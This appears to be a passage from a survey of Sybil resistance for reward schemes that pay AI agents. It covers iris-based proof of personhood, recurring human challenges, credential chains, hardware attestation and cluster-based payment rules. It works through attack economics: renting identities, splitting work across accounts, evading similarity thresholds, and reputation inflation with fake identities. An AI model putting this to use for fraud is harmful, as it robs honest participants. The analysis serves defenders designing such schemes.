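where *n* is the number of identities she can cash in, *S* is the sum for each, *c* is the cost of each extra fake and *F* is the cost of preparation. Suppose *S* is $10, *c* is $5 and *F* is $2,000. If the organiser puts up $1,000, she can cash in 100 fakes and loses $1,500. If it puts up $10,000, she can cash in 1,000 and makes $3,000. Porobov therefore raises the total in steps as well. A small, cheap test can't show what an attacker would do for a million dollars.

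Porobov compares paying attackers, which some people find perverse, to a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find weaknesses in its software. The comparison is fair as long as the organiser uses the result to improve its checks or reduce its rewards, and the pool limits how much the organiser can lose.

The organiser of a reward scheme should compare the price of forging an identity with everything that identity can earn before it expires. In the auction, an attacker destroys the identity and receives a single payment, but in a reward scheme she keeps it and can be paid again. If an identity costs $30 to forge and earns her $5 a month, she makes a profit from the seventh month onwards.

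Porobov also expects three independent verifications to have a combined price of forgery roughly equal to the sum of their separate prices. This seems too high when the attacker hires people, because one recruit may be willing to use their iris, passport and phone in one afternoon. The attacker has to find and persuade that person only once, which is another case of identity amortization.

### Asking for a human again and again

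Getting a World ID takes one visit to an Orb, and the holder's agents can keep using the ID afterwards. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes repeated tests for a human, with each identity having to solve a new challenge within a short time limit in every period. The system ties each challenge to one identity and one period, so nobody can reuse an answer or prepare it in advance.

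Maleki and colleagues assume that an attacker can hire people, and try to make her hire more of them as she adds identities. If she has *m* people and each can solve at most *τ* challenges per period, she can keep at most

m × τ

identities active. Twice as many identities therefore need twice as much human work in every period.

An attacker may still be able to pay workers to complete the challenges at very low cost. If a challenge takes ten seconds, each identity faces one a day, and workers earn $2 an hour, keeping an identity active costs about half a cent a day, or 17 cents a month. If the challenges come one after another, one worker can handle 2,880 identities in an eight-hour day. Giving everyone the challenge at the same moment, as Idena did, would prevent this, but the attacker could still pay many people about 50 cents each for 15 minutes of work.

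More frequent challenges would burden honest owners too, as harder computing tests do. At $2 an hour, cancelling the gain from a second identity would again take about 41 hours a month, this time of a person's attention. People with higher wages would give up first. Frequent challenges also defeat the purpose of having an agent, since its owner would have to stay awake to answer them.

AI solvers are a separate threat because the argument assumes that people can solve the challenges in time and machines almost never can. Maleki and colleagues report a first experiment in which people solved them within seconds and the automated systems of the day struggled. They acknowledge that this gap may close, and propose switching to new kinds of challenge. The defence then depends on someone always finding a quick task that people can do and the latest models cannot. In August 2022, Idena had to start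 disguising its pictures against image recognition.

The proof treats the machines' contribution as negligible, but even a small success rate could matter. If software solves 1% of challenges and registration is free, an attacker with 10,000 identities keeps about 100 of them active in each period without hiring anyone. A system of recurring challenges therefore also needs a charge or limit on registration.

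### People without an Orb and agents without a person

Verification by iris scan excludes anyone who can't or won't be scanned. World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but full proof of being a unique human still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has also struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

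World has responded partly by offering more uses for the credential. In April 2026 it announced links with companies including Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. It later opened AgentKit to individual users of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, as Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes. In October it added tools for banks, including checks on AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). Sites can also accept payment instead of proof, as Exa does. This works for selling searches because a person without an Orb nearby loses only a free sample, but in a scheme that pays people, that person would lose the whole reward.

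#### Privacy

The Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) presents the credential as a private way to prove that someone is a real, unique human. World keeps the iris code in encrypted pieces across several computers and stores the iris image only if the person agrees. These precautions matter because nobody can change an iris after a leak. An attacker with stolen iris data and a way to fool an Orb could try to have the victim's credential reissued. World expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs, according to its own technical paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote.

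Delegating to agents also creates a privacy risk. A site finds a person's anonymous identifier by looking up her agent's wallet in a public registry. As Exa describes it, the lookup doesn't depend on which site makes it, so two sites would apparently get the same identifier. They could then connect the activities of all her agents without knowing her name, which the 2024 requirement of unlinkability was meant to prevent. To enforce a shared quota, a site does need to know which of its own visitors share it, but giving each person a different identifier at each site would be enough for that.

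#### The issuer's power

An issuer that created 1,000 false credentials could collect 1,000 rewards without the organiser being able to tell. The issuer could also shut a person out of every scheme that relied on it. World compares its credential to a power of attorney. In The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*, the company behind World says sites can still block users they think are acting in bad faith. Blocking users doesn't protect anyone from the issuer.

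Organisers could reduce their dependence on World by accepting credentials from several issuers, but a person could then enrol once with each. With five issuers, an attacker would have five times as many identities as an honest person who enrolled with only one. The issuers could prevent this only by comparing their records, which would weaken privacy and make them act as a single authority again.

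#### Agents that belong to organisations

Many agents work for a company, a university department or a group of volunteers, so no single human is the obvious sponsor. If one employee registers all of a company's agents, they share one person's quota, and someone has to register them again when she leaves. If a company has 500 employees and they all lend their credentials, it can collect 500 rewards, each backed by a real human. This second arrangement resembles an Idena pool, except that the employees may know exactly what they have agreed to.

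World is working with business software companies on proving that a unique human stands behind an agent. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Okta, which manages employees' logins, was launching a feature for delegating to agents. Such a feature can record which employee authorised an agent, but it doesn't determine whether the company counts as one participant or 500. An organiser may do better with a credential for the company itself.

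### The price of one more person

An attacker needs another person's cooperation for each additional accepted identity. At Idena, paying for it at a local wage for 15 minutes would have cost less than a dollar per test, and the alleged price of a World ID in 2023 was $30. Attackers can register more agents with their own credential almost for free, but under a per-human rule they earn nothing extra. Honest entrants may pay no fee, but they have to either reach an Orb and accept an iris scan or give up time for every recurring test. This excludes people who can't do either, as well as agents without a human sponsor. One controller can still collect many rewards by using other people's credentials.

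## Signed credentials that tie agents to developers, operators and hardware

Organisers who want to pay companies as well as individuals need a credential that a company can hold. A business registrar could vouch for a company using its registration documents, and a developer that sells access to an AI model could vouch for the firms that build agents on it using their billing details. The company could then vouch for its own agents, so an organiser could trace a claim back to the company behind it. However, this arrangement does not limit a company to one credential.

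### From certificate to payment

Digital signatures use pairs of keys. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. Suppose an operator, meaning a company that runs agents, wants to claim a reward:

1. A registrar or developer checks who the operator is and signs a certificate for the operator's public key.
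2. The operator creates a pair of keys for one running agent and signs a certificate for the agent's public key.
3. The agent finishes a job and signs a claim that names the job and the account that should receive the money.
4. The organiser checks all three signatures and asks whether either issuer has revoked its certificate.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's certificate | The issuer accepted this operator | Whether the same people hold other certificates |
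| Agent's certificate | The operator approved this key | How many other keys it approved, and whether they all serve one agent |
| Signature on the claim | Somebody with the agent's key made the claim | Whether the agent did the work |
| Revocation status | The issuer has not withdrawn the certificate | Whether the issuer has missed a reason to withdraw it |

None of these checks shows that a participant is unique. If an operator issues keys to 20 agents, all 20 can make valid claims, so the organiser has to count operators instead of agents, much as Exa counts humans.

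Revocation makes the chain more useful than a set of unconnected accounts, because withdrawing the operator's certificate cuts off all 20 agents at once. Revocation deters little if the operator can get a new certificate for $10. Reid and colleagues also note that a decentralised system has no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Such systems usually rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work badly for long-running agents. This is less of a problem for a reward scheme than for most systems, because it only needs to check that a credential is still valid just before it pays.

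### IDs for individual instances

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as a description of the system and a record of past incidents. Attackers must not be able to alter an ID in transit, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing encryption and signature methods could deal with all three attacks. They leave aside whether the issuer deserves trust.

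An instance is far too small a unit for a reward scheme. A user can create another instance, with a genuine ID, by clicking "new chat" or asking for a different answer to the same question. If an organiser paid a reward for each ID, the user could collect more rewards by repeating either action.

The design is meant for tracing incidents, but its links from each instance to its ancestors could also help an organiser. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents using models from several companies and has each make scam phone calls. Investigators follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. An organiser could follow the same links to give an agent and all its descendants a single reward between them.

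Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users can avoid these links by pasting one session's contents into a new one. To catch this, the company running the model would have to compare what its users type, which Chan and colleagues consider appropriate only when the stakes are high. An attacker may not even need to copy a session, because if she opens 20 new sessions and gives each the same instructions, none of them descends from another.

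The company's record of which account started each session would expose her. Chan and colleagues treat that record as a privacy risk because hackers could steal it and governments could demand it. They would attach a user's identity to an ID only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure, and a $1,000 prize pool probably doesn't qualify.

### Delegation from a named user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that identify the user as well as the agent. The design extends OpenID Connect, the system that lets people log in to one site with an account from another, such as Google. The agent presents three signed tokens: one from the login provider that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token signed by the user. The delegation token refers to the other two and sets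 out what the agent may do and when its authority ends.

If one user's agents submit 20 claims with 20 delegation tokens, the organiser can see that the tokens all point to the same user and treat the claims as coming from one claimant. Instance IDs don't make this possible unless the issuer adds the user's identity.

However, the user's token is only as unique as the account behind it. South and colleagues suggest linking it to an email account, as ordinary apps do, or to a stronger form of digital identity. With email, someone with five addresses can count as five users. The paper mentions proof of personhood as one way to strengthen this link, and a reward scheme would need something like it.

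Users would have to authorise their agents separately at each service. The login provider would also see every service that an agent visits and could build a detailed profile of the user. South and colleagues mention one remedy, a different pseudonym for each service, which would still let a reward scheme group one user's agents.

Authorisation is harder to trace when agents delegate work to other agents. If agent A asks agent B for help and B passes part of the job to agent C, a service dealing with C may need to check which human started the job. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain do this. Better standards would help honest users prove who authorised an agent, but they wouldn't expose a controller who gives two agents separate credentials and never records a link between them.

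### Open registration under ERC-8004

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the agent registries in *ERC-8004* without discussing Sybil attacks. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. According to this text, the protocol's contribution is to make feedback public in a common format, and other companies will work out which reviewers to trust.

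Registration involves no issuer at all. Anyone with a wallet can create an identity, even without describing the agent, and can later transfer the identity to someone else. A signature then proves control of the wallet, which is the weakest kind of credential in this section. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* shows what the registries contained on three blockchains by 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
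|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers largely because their wallets got their first money from the same source. A shared source is good evidence of a common owner but not proof, since a platform might fund its customers' wallets.

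An even spread of agents across wallets is poor evidence of an even spread across owners. Judged by wallets alone, BNB Smart Chain looks like the healthiest of the three markets, because the top 1% of wallets own only 12.1% of the agents, against 58.5% on Ethereum, and almost nobody registers agents in batches. Yet the study still flagged most of its reviewers. The registry's ban on owners rating their own agents has the same weakness, because an owner can use a second wallet.

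Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. They accept that many may be fake and try to limit the damage. In their system, participants extend a fixed amount of trust to one another, and each payment needs a path with enough unused trust. If honest participants extend a total of 20 units to an attacker's accounts, honest buyers can have at most 20 units at risk with her at any time. Creating 10,000 more accounts that trust only each other would not raise that limit.

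This protects buyers from providers who take the money and deliver nothing. It protects a shared reward pool less, because the trust used for a payment becomes available again once the buyer is satisfied. An owner can therefore keep several accounts earning if they all do acceptable work.

### Agent identity standards in 2026

Agents can already use the standards that people use to log in, but these standards suit them poorly. OAuth, the standard behind most requests to let an app use an account, is designed for cases where a person is present to agree and one app then acts directly on her behalf. According to *AI Identity*, an agent using this system often either reuses its owner's token, which makes the two indistinguishable, or gets a permanent key with far more access than it needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a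 draft for agents that was still at an early stage in April 2026. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), which is one person's proposal despite its title, would add delegation chains and attestation checks to OpenID Connect.

Similarly, Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status. They also note that developers often use standards that are still drafts, as happened with ERC-8004.

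Payment companies may be further along in practice. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things with their card. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Banks normally check their customers' identities, so a card is a better sign of a distinct person than an email address, although many people have several cards.

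Reid and colleagues find that most of the underlying cryptographic standards are mature, but that there is no issuer whose credentials everyone would accept. They compare this to the gap Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

Such a service would make signatures easier to check, but it would work badly for reward schemes if it copied Let's Encrypt too closely. A website's certificate shows that the applicant controls the web address, and one person can control hundreds of addresses. A free, automatic issuer of agent certificates would likewise certify a thousand agents for anyone who asked, so reward schemes need an issuer that refuses some requests.

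### Keys in software and keys in hardware

A software key is a file, so copying all of an agent's files also copies its key. Both agents then sign with the same key and an organiser counts them as one participant, so copying a key is not in itself a Sybil attack. To collect a second reward, the owner needs a second key and a certificate for it.

When a key is copied, the organiser also can't tell which copy signed a claim, and a thief with the key can redirect the owner's rewards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that agent IDs can be stolen and that those based on certificate authorities inherit the authorities' weaknesses. If the issuer revokes the key, the honest original stops working along with the stolen copy.

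A secure chip protects the private key from theft by creating it internally and never releasing it. The computer sends the chip a message and gets back a signature. A copy of the agent on another machine has no key of its own, but it could still send its claims to the first machine for signing. The signature proves that the chip signed the claim, but not where the agent was running or how many agents were using the chip.

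#### How attestation works

With *attestation*, the chip provides signed evidence about itself. Typically, the organiser sends a random number, and the device returns a signed message containing that number, a new public key and a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The device signs the message with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The organiser checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

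If everything matches, the organiser knows that a genuine device holds the key or is running the expected program. This is valuable for checking work, and Xia and colleagues include hardware attestation among the proofs a blockchain could use to check that an agent's transaction was correct. Attestation is much less useful for counting agents, because two copies of a program have the same fingerprint whether they belong to one attacker or to two honest customers of the same company.

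#### Why the issuer needs a quota

One device can create many keys and produce a genuine attestation for each, so 50 identities on one device would all pass unless the issuer recognises the device and limits how many identities it accepts from it. If a suitable device costs $200, an attacker who wants 50 identities needs $10,000 of hardware when the limit is one identity per device, but only $200 when the limit is 50, which is another case of identity amortization.

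Even under the strict limit, buying a device for a second identity is worthwhile if the rewards continue. In a pool that pays out $1,000 every month, a second identity earns its owner an extra $81.82 a month at first, so a $200 device pays for itself in the third month. She can also use the same device to register with other schemes.

A strict limit on the number of agents registered per device causes problems for honest users. A cloud server may run agents for 100 unrelated customers, and a limit of one would admit only the first customer to register. If the limit survives a factory reset, the buyer of a used device may be unable to register an agent because the previous owner already did, but clearing it would let an attacker register repeatedly by resetting her device.

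The issuer also has to recognise the device, and some attestation systems deliberately prevent this. They give a large batch of devices the same certificate so that websites can't track any one of them. This also means the issuer can't tell 50 devices from one device that has registered 50 times. An intermediary could see the device's real identity once and issue a single pseudonym for each reward scheme, but the organiser would then have to trust the intermediary as well.

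#### Trusting the manufacturer

Like any issuer, a manufacturer could create false credentials, and so could a thief who obtained its signing key. Researchers have also published ways of extracting secrets from several kinds of secure hardware, often with physical access to the device. The need for physical access is little obstacle to a Sybil attacker, who owns the device and can work on it for as long as she likes, though it helps against a remote hacker or someone who briefly steals a phone.

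The damage from one extracted key depends on the same privacy choice. If each device has its own certified key and the issuer enforces a quota per key, the attacker is limited to one device's quota. If thousands of devices share the key, she can use it to simulate as many as she wants. The manufacturer could revoke the shared key, but this would lock out every honest owner whose device uses it.

### When the issuer profits from certifying

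An issuer that earns money from its agents' rewards has a reason to be careless. Suppose a developer takes 20% of what its customers' agents earn and has certified four of the ten agents in the $1,000 pool. It makes $80. If it certifies ten extra accounts for those customers without checking them, the organiser pays each of the 20 accounts $50. The developer now has 14 accounts and makes $140, while the other six agents' payments fall from $100 to $50.

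In general, suppose a developer takes a share *r* of its agents' rewards and has certified *d* of the *n* accounts that split a pool of *V*. Certifying one more account gains it

rV(n − d)/(n(n + 1))

With the figures above, the first extra certificate is worth $10.91 to the developer. The gain shrinks as the developer's share of the accounts grows. It falls to zero if the developer has certified every account, because a new account then only moves money between the developer's own customers. Small developers therefore have more to gain from lax checks, and they may also have less reputation to lose.

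An independent registrar that charges for each certificate has a similar incentive, since it loses a fee when it refuses an applicant. An organiser could itself pay the registrar, or require a deposit that the registrar loses if it certifies duplicates. Both would help, though a deposit works only when somebody finds the duplicates. A cap of, say, five certificates per developer is easier to enforce, but it would be unfair to a developer with 500 genuine customers and would give developers a reason to sell their places.

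#### One owner with several companies

Even a careful registrar may certify the same owner more than once if the owner has several companies. Suppose forming and maintaining a company costs $500 a year, or about $42 a month. If ten owners equally share a pool that pays out $1,000 a month, one of them would do best by adding five extra companies. They would cost her $208 a month, and her six companies together would collect $400. The other nine owners would each get $67 instead of $100.

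A registrar could ask who owns each company and treat those with the same owner as one. This would work if owners answered honestly, but a dishonest owner could name friends or paid strangers instead, much as Idena's operators paid people to take its tests. Some legal wrappers for AI agents might make extra companies even cheaper.

#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so its developer usually doesn't know who is using it, earns nothing from certifying a stranger's agent, and might be blamed for what the agent does. The developer could sign the model file, but every downloaded copy would carry the same signature.

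Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they run, but Reid and colleagues point out that these platforms have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own systems could be locked out of services or forced to use a company's system. South and colleagues suggest that an organisation can issue credentials from its own staff login system. That works inside the organisation, but an outside reward scheme has little reason to accept credentials that an applicant issued to itself.

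A hosting company could vouch for agents that run on its servers. For agents that run on home computers, the organiser may have to issue credentials itself and choose its own way to tell applicants apart.

### Binding every agent to a principal

Reid and colleagues recommend "principal binding", which ties each agent to a human principal so that others can see when several agents share one. In their example, an agent inflates its own reputation with praise from fake identities, and the reputation system discards that praise once it traces the identities to one principal. A reward scheme could likewise combine all of a principal's claims before paying.

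The proposal is sound, and it deals with the attack in which an operator with one certificate issues 20 agent keys. But it works only if each person has just one root credential. Otherwise, an attacker can bind her 20 agents to 20 principals. Reid and colleagues list this requirement as a separate control, called proof of personhood, and admit that the usual methods, such as checking official documents or phone numbers, are not easy to scale. They also suggest looking for clusters of accounts that behave alike, which could catch some attackers who use multiple principals.

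Reid and colleagues are pessimistic about open environments, where nobody has the authority to make agents carry an identity. A reward scheme is better placed because the organiser decides who gets paid and can refuse unbound agents, though it still has to accept the costs.

#### Privacy

As with AgentKit, schemes that can identify the same principal behind an agent can combine their records unless each scheme gets a different pseudonym. The issuer would still know who the principal is. Separate pseudonyms would also make Reid and colleagues' reputation example harder to carry out across several markets, because a market that has only its own pseudonyms can't detect that praise from elsewhere has the same source.

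#### Administration

Operators have to issue a key for every new agent, revoke the keys of old ones and update the records when an agent changes owner. Software can do most of this, even if keys expire every day. But with daily expiry, an agent that loses contact with its issuer for a day would be unable to claim its pay. Registering a short-lived agent may also take longer than the job it was created to do.

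The organiser also has to decide who counts as a principal. Suppose 91 independent customers use agents from one platform, and nine other owners run their own. If the organiser counts the platform as a single principal, the platform gets $100 of the $1,000, or about $1.10 for each customer. If the organiser counts customers individually, each of the 100 people gets $10. Counting customers is fairer if they really are independent, but it relies on the platform to report them honestly, and the platform earns more by overreporting.

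#### Small operators

Identity checks tend to cost about the same for a hobbyist as for a large company. If verification costs $300 a year, a hobbyist who earns $100 a month from one pool spends a quarter of those earnings on it, while a company that earns the same amount from each of 50 pools spends 0.5%. People who use open-weight models may also have trouble finding an issuer at any price. An organiser could help honest newcomers by paying for the first check, but an attacker with several companies would claim that payment for each one.

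### The cost of one more certificate

An attacker can create another agent key for almost nothing. If the organiser groups agents by operator or user, she also needs a certificate for another operator or user, and its price depends on what the issuer requires. That could be a free email account, a company that costs $42 a month or a $200 device. She can still multiply her accounts by using several companies, issuers or devices, and an issuer that shares in her rewards may even help her. Honest entrants have to pass the issuer's checks, keep their credentials up to date and let the issuer see some of what they do. These requirements are most likely to exclude small operators and people who run open-weight models.

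## Paying the controller instead of each account

An organiser who learns that one operator holds 20 accounts still has to decide what to pay. If every participant gets the same amount, the organiser can pay the operator once. The decision is harder when pay depends on the work, because the accounts may hold copies of one piece of work, separate parts of it, or work similar to a stranger's. Burnat and Davidson propose a general solution, the quotient method, which sorts contributions into groups and pays the groups.

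### From accounts to clusters

The method has five steps:

1. The organiser compares contributions in pairs and links any two that seem to be the same thing. The evidence might be identical files, similar content, a shared source label or a record of who owns the accounts.
2. Contributions that are linked, directly or through a chain of others, form a cluster.
3. The organiser reduces each cluster to a representative, for example by keeping one copy of each item, so that ten copies have no more influence than one.
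4. It calculates the Shapley value of each cluster, as if the clusters were the participants.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

In the earlier example of two agents that could each do a whole task alone, one owner raised her Shapley payment from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a copy. Under the quotient method, the organiser links her two identical submissions, so there are still two clusters, and each receives 1/2. Her two accounts get 1/4 each, so her total stays at 1/2. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the organiser no longer pays each reported account its Shapley value.

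Burnat and Davidson prove that a controller gains exactly nothing from extra identities if two conditions hold:

- The attack leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged.
- The controller's accounts together receive the same share of each cluster's payment as her single account would have.

The first condition keeps the value of every cluster the same, and the second keeps her share of it the same. If either fails, her gain is at most

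A + L + D + 2Kη

A is what she gains by taking a larger share of existing clusters. L is the value of any new clusters that the organiser failed to link to her old ones, and D is the change in the value of the old ones. In the last term, which allows for estimation error, K is the number of clusters after the attack and η is the largest error in any cluster's value. The bound doesn't cover attacks that merge several of the controller's own clusters.

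### Duplicates and clean splits

Burnat and Davidson tested the method in their simulated market with eight providers. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of its honest payment, averaged over 50 runs.

| Payment rule | Duplicates spread over several accounts | Clean split over three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each account | 1.74 | 1.60 |
| Quotient method, linking similar examples | 0.96 | 1.61 |
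| Quotient method, linking shared source labels | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Quotient method, true owners known | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The method removes the gain from duplicates, even when the attacker alters them slightly. Burnat and Davidson attribute the small shortfall from 1 to noise in the estimates. The method doesn't stop an attacker from gaining by dividing its examples among accounts without repeating any. The organiser then has nothing to link the accounts by, so three such accounts form three clusters and earn what three separate providers would.

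These results concern only payments. If an organiser pays for representatives but trains the final model on everything submitted, duplicates could still distort the model.

### When the organiser links the wrong accounts

The organiser can mistakenly miss a link between accounts with the same owner (a *false split*) or link accounts with different owners (a *false merge*). Burnat and Davidson started with perfect knowledge of ownership, added errors at random, and divided each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. The attacker again used slightly altered duplicates, which multiplied its payment by 1.71 without a defence.

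| Error rate | Attacker's multiple with false splits only | Attacker's multiple with false merges only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 2.46 |

At a false-merge rate of 20%, the defence is worse than no defence. The example with two agents shows why. If the organiser wrongly links their work, it forms one cluster worth 1, and owners with one account each get 1/2. If one owner opens a second account, she gets 2/3, and with ten accounts she gets 10/11. At a rate of 40%, false links probably join most of the market into one cluster, so equal division amounts to equal pay per account. That rule multiplied an attacker's income by 2.40 in the same market, which is close to 2.46.

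Missing links do less damage because accounts can stay connected through other accounts. If each link has a 40% chance of being missing, three accounts that should all be linked still form one cluster about 65% of the time.

The organiser can reduce the harm from false merges by dividing a cluster's payment according to how many distinct items each account contributed. An item that an owner submits ten times still counts once. In a separate set of runs with a 20% false-merge rate, this lowered the attacker's multiple from 1.80 to 1.38 for duplicates and from 1.82 to 0.84 for clean splits, so clean splitting lost money. But the organiser needs a fixed rule for who owns an item that several accounts submit, and an attacker must not be able to influence that decision.

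#### Choosing how similar is too similar

An organiser who links similar content has to set a similarity threshold, and the right one depends on the material. For news articles, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 (on a scale with a maximum of 1) removed the gain from altered duplicates, but 0.95 missed most of the duplicates and the attacker collected 1.78 times its honest payment. In the simulated market, 0.95 worked well and 0.85 was too loose. Against a clean split, 0.85 raised the attacker's payment from 1.60 to 1.84 times its honest payment, because it linked honest providers to one another.

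Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range for the threshold from a sample of the material before making any payments. For a set of photographs not used to develop the method, they predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00. At thresholds of 0.80 and above, the attacker received the same payment as it would have for behaving honestly, while at 0.65 and below it received twice as much. The same attack also gained nothing under ordinary Shapley payments, so the test shows that a threshold set too low can create an opportunity for attack, but not that a good threshold stops one.

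### From training data to agents' work

All these experiments used training data. To apply the method to agents, an organiser would have to value any group of contributions. It can do this for training data by retraining a small classifier without one provider's examples, though even this is slow. A single run with eight providers and 100 news articles each took over two hours. For agents, the organiser would have to repeat the job without some of them, which could be expensive and may be impossible if the job was, say, a negotiation with a customer.

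Links would also have to reflect where work came from rather than how it looks. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* tested a method that groups reports by similarity, using reports that a small language model wrote about the revenue of invented companies. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the average number of groups by 1.4. A fourfold change in the number of underlying sources changed it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero, so an organiser using this method would mostly reward varied wording.

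Two honest owners may also run the same model and get nearly the same answer. Linking their agents and paying them as one would be a false merge. Suppose two agents find different software bugs worth $300 each, but their reports look so alike that the organiser keeps only one. It would then pay each owner $150 instead of $300.

Treating duplicate agents as one is only approximately right, because a second reading of the same document can correct some mistakes in the first. The estimates in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* imply that a second reading by the same model reduces the variance of the error by about 9% compared with a single reading, and that any number of further readings can reduce it by at most about 19%. A second copy therefore merits a small payment, much less than the first. These figures apply to one small model and one kind of document, so a duplicate could be worth much more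 or much less on another task.

### Credentials and clean splits

A verified controller credential can show that two accounts have the same controller even after a clean split, when their work gives no evidence of it. In the translation example, A raised its payment from 1/2 to 2/3 by dividing its English half between two accounts. The two accounts share no sentences, but if both have credentials that lead back to A, the organiser can put them in one cluster, so that A and B each get 1/2 again.

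The organiser could also pay A directly and let it divide the money among its accounts. A would then gain nothing by adding accounts, and the organiser wouldn't need a rule for splitting the payment among them. The organiser would still need a rule for splitting payment between A and B if A had copied B's work, because a credential identifies who submitted the work but not who made it.

#### When the registry is incomplete

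If a registry links only some of a controller's accounts, the organiser counts each unlinked account as another participant. In the $1,000 pool with ten owners, an owner with ten accounts collects $526 if nothing links them and $100 if the registry links them all. If it links only eight, the organiser counts her as three participants and pays her $250.

False splits had a small effect in the simulation, but they occurred at random, whereas an attacker can choose which accounts to leave unconnected, for instance by using an issuer that doesn't share its records. With three unconnected accounts in the simulated market, a clean split would again earn the attacker about 1.6 times the honest amount.

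The organiser could refuse to pay anyone outside the registry, which removes the attacker's gain but also excludes honest people without credentials. It could instead treat all unregistered accounts as one participant, which limits the gain to one extra share. The owner with two missed accounts would then collect at most $182 instead of $250. Honest people without credentials would still lose heavily. If 30 of them joined ten registered owners, they would share $91, or about $3 each.

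Another option, which Reid and colleagues suggest as a fallback, is to look for signs of common control. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposed trust protocol for agents, looks for accounts endorsed by mostly the same agents. Its measure is based on the number of shared endorsers divided by the number who endorse either account, with a threshold of 0.8. In the simplest version, two accounts with ten endorsers each are linked if they share nine, but not if they share eight. An attacker who knows the threshold could stay below it by varying the endorsers, and the paper leaves performance under attack as an open question.

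#### Paying for units of work

For some kinds of work, the organiser can deal with clean splits without knowing who owns the accounts. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating a Shapley value for each data point and paying each account the sum for the points it holds, so moving points between accounts doesn't change their combined payment. The paper proves that this is the only rule that meets a set of fairness conditions, one of which is that nobody's payment depends on how others divide their data among accounts.

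Suppose A supplies 200 English sentences, B supplies 100 French ones, and the buyer needs all 300. Each sentence earns 1/300 of the value, so A gets 2/3 however many accounts it uses and has no incentive to add more. But the rule creates an incentive to split sentences. If half a sentence counted as a unit, A could raise its share to 4/5 by cutting each of its sentences in two.

The units therefore have to be fixed before anyone submits work, and duplicates must not count as new units. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by collapsing duplicates, then adding up the values of the remaining units. This seems practical for photographs or labelled examples, but the unit seems harder to define for an agent's research report, which its owner could submit as one long document or five short ones.

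### Limiting payments by trust

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the trust that participants extend to one another to limit how much honest buyers can have at risk with an attacker. It works without identifying who controls an account.

If a buyer wants to pay a provider $10, a program on the blockchain checks that $10 of unused trust is available along a path between them, or along several paths combined. It then transfers the money and reserves that trust, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

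- If it is positive, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer extends another $10 of trust directly to the provider.
- If it is neutral, or the buyer gives none before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again.
- If it is negative, the reserved trust disappears permanently from every link that the payment used.

#### The bound

Let F be the most that honest participants can lose to an attacker at a given moment, and let C be the total trust, reserved or unused, on links that lead from honest accounts to hers. Zhang and colleagues prove that

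F ≤ C

Any path from an honest buyer to the attacker must cross at least one of those links, and the same trust can't support two payments at once. Links among the attacker's own accounts don't count towards C, so extra accounts don't raise the limit.

The bound applies at a single moment and doesn't limit losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the attacker can repeat the fraud. With $20 of trust leading to her accounts, she could take $20 a week, or $1,040 a year. Positive feedback from satisfied buyers also increases C.

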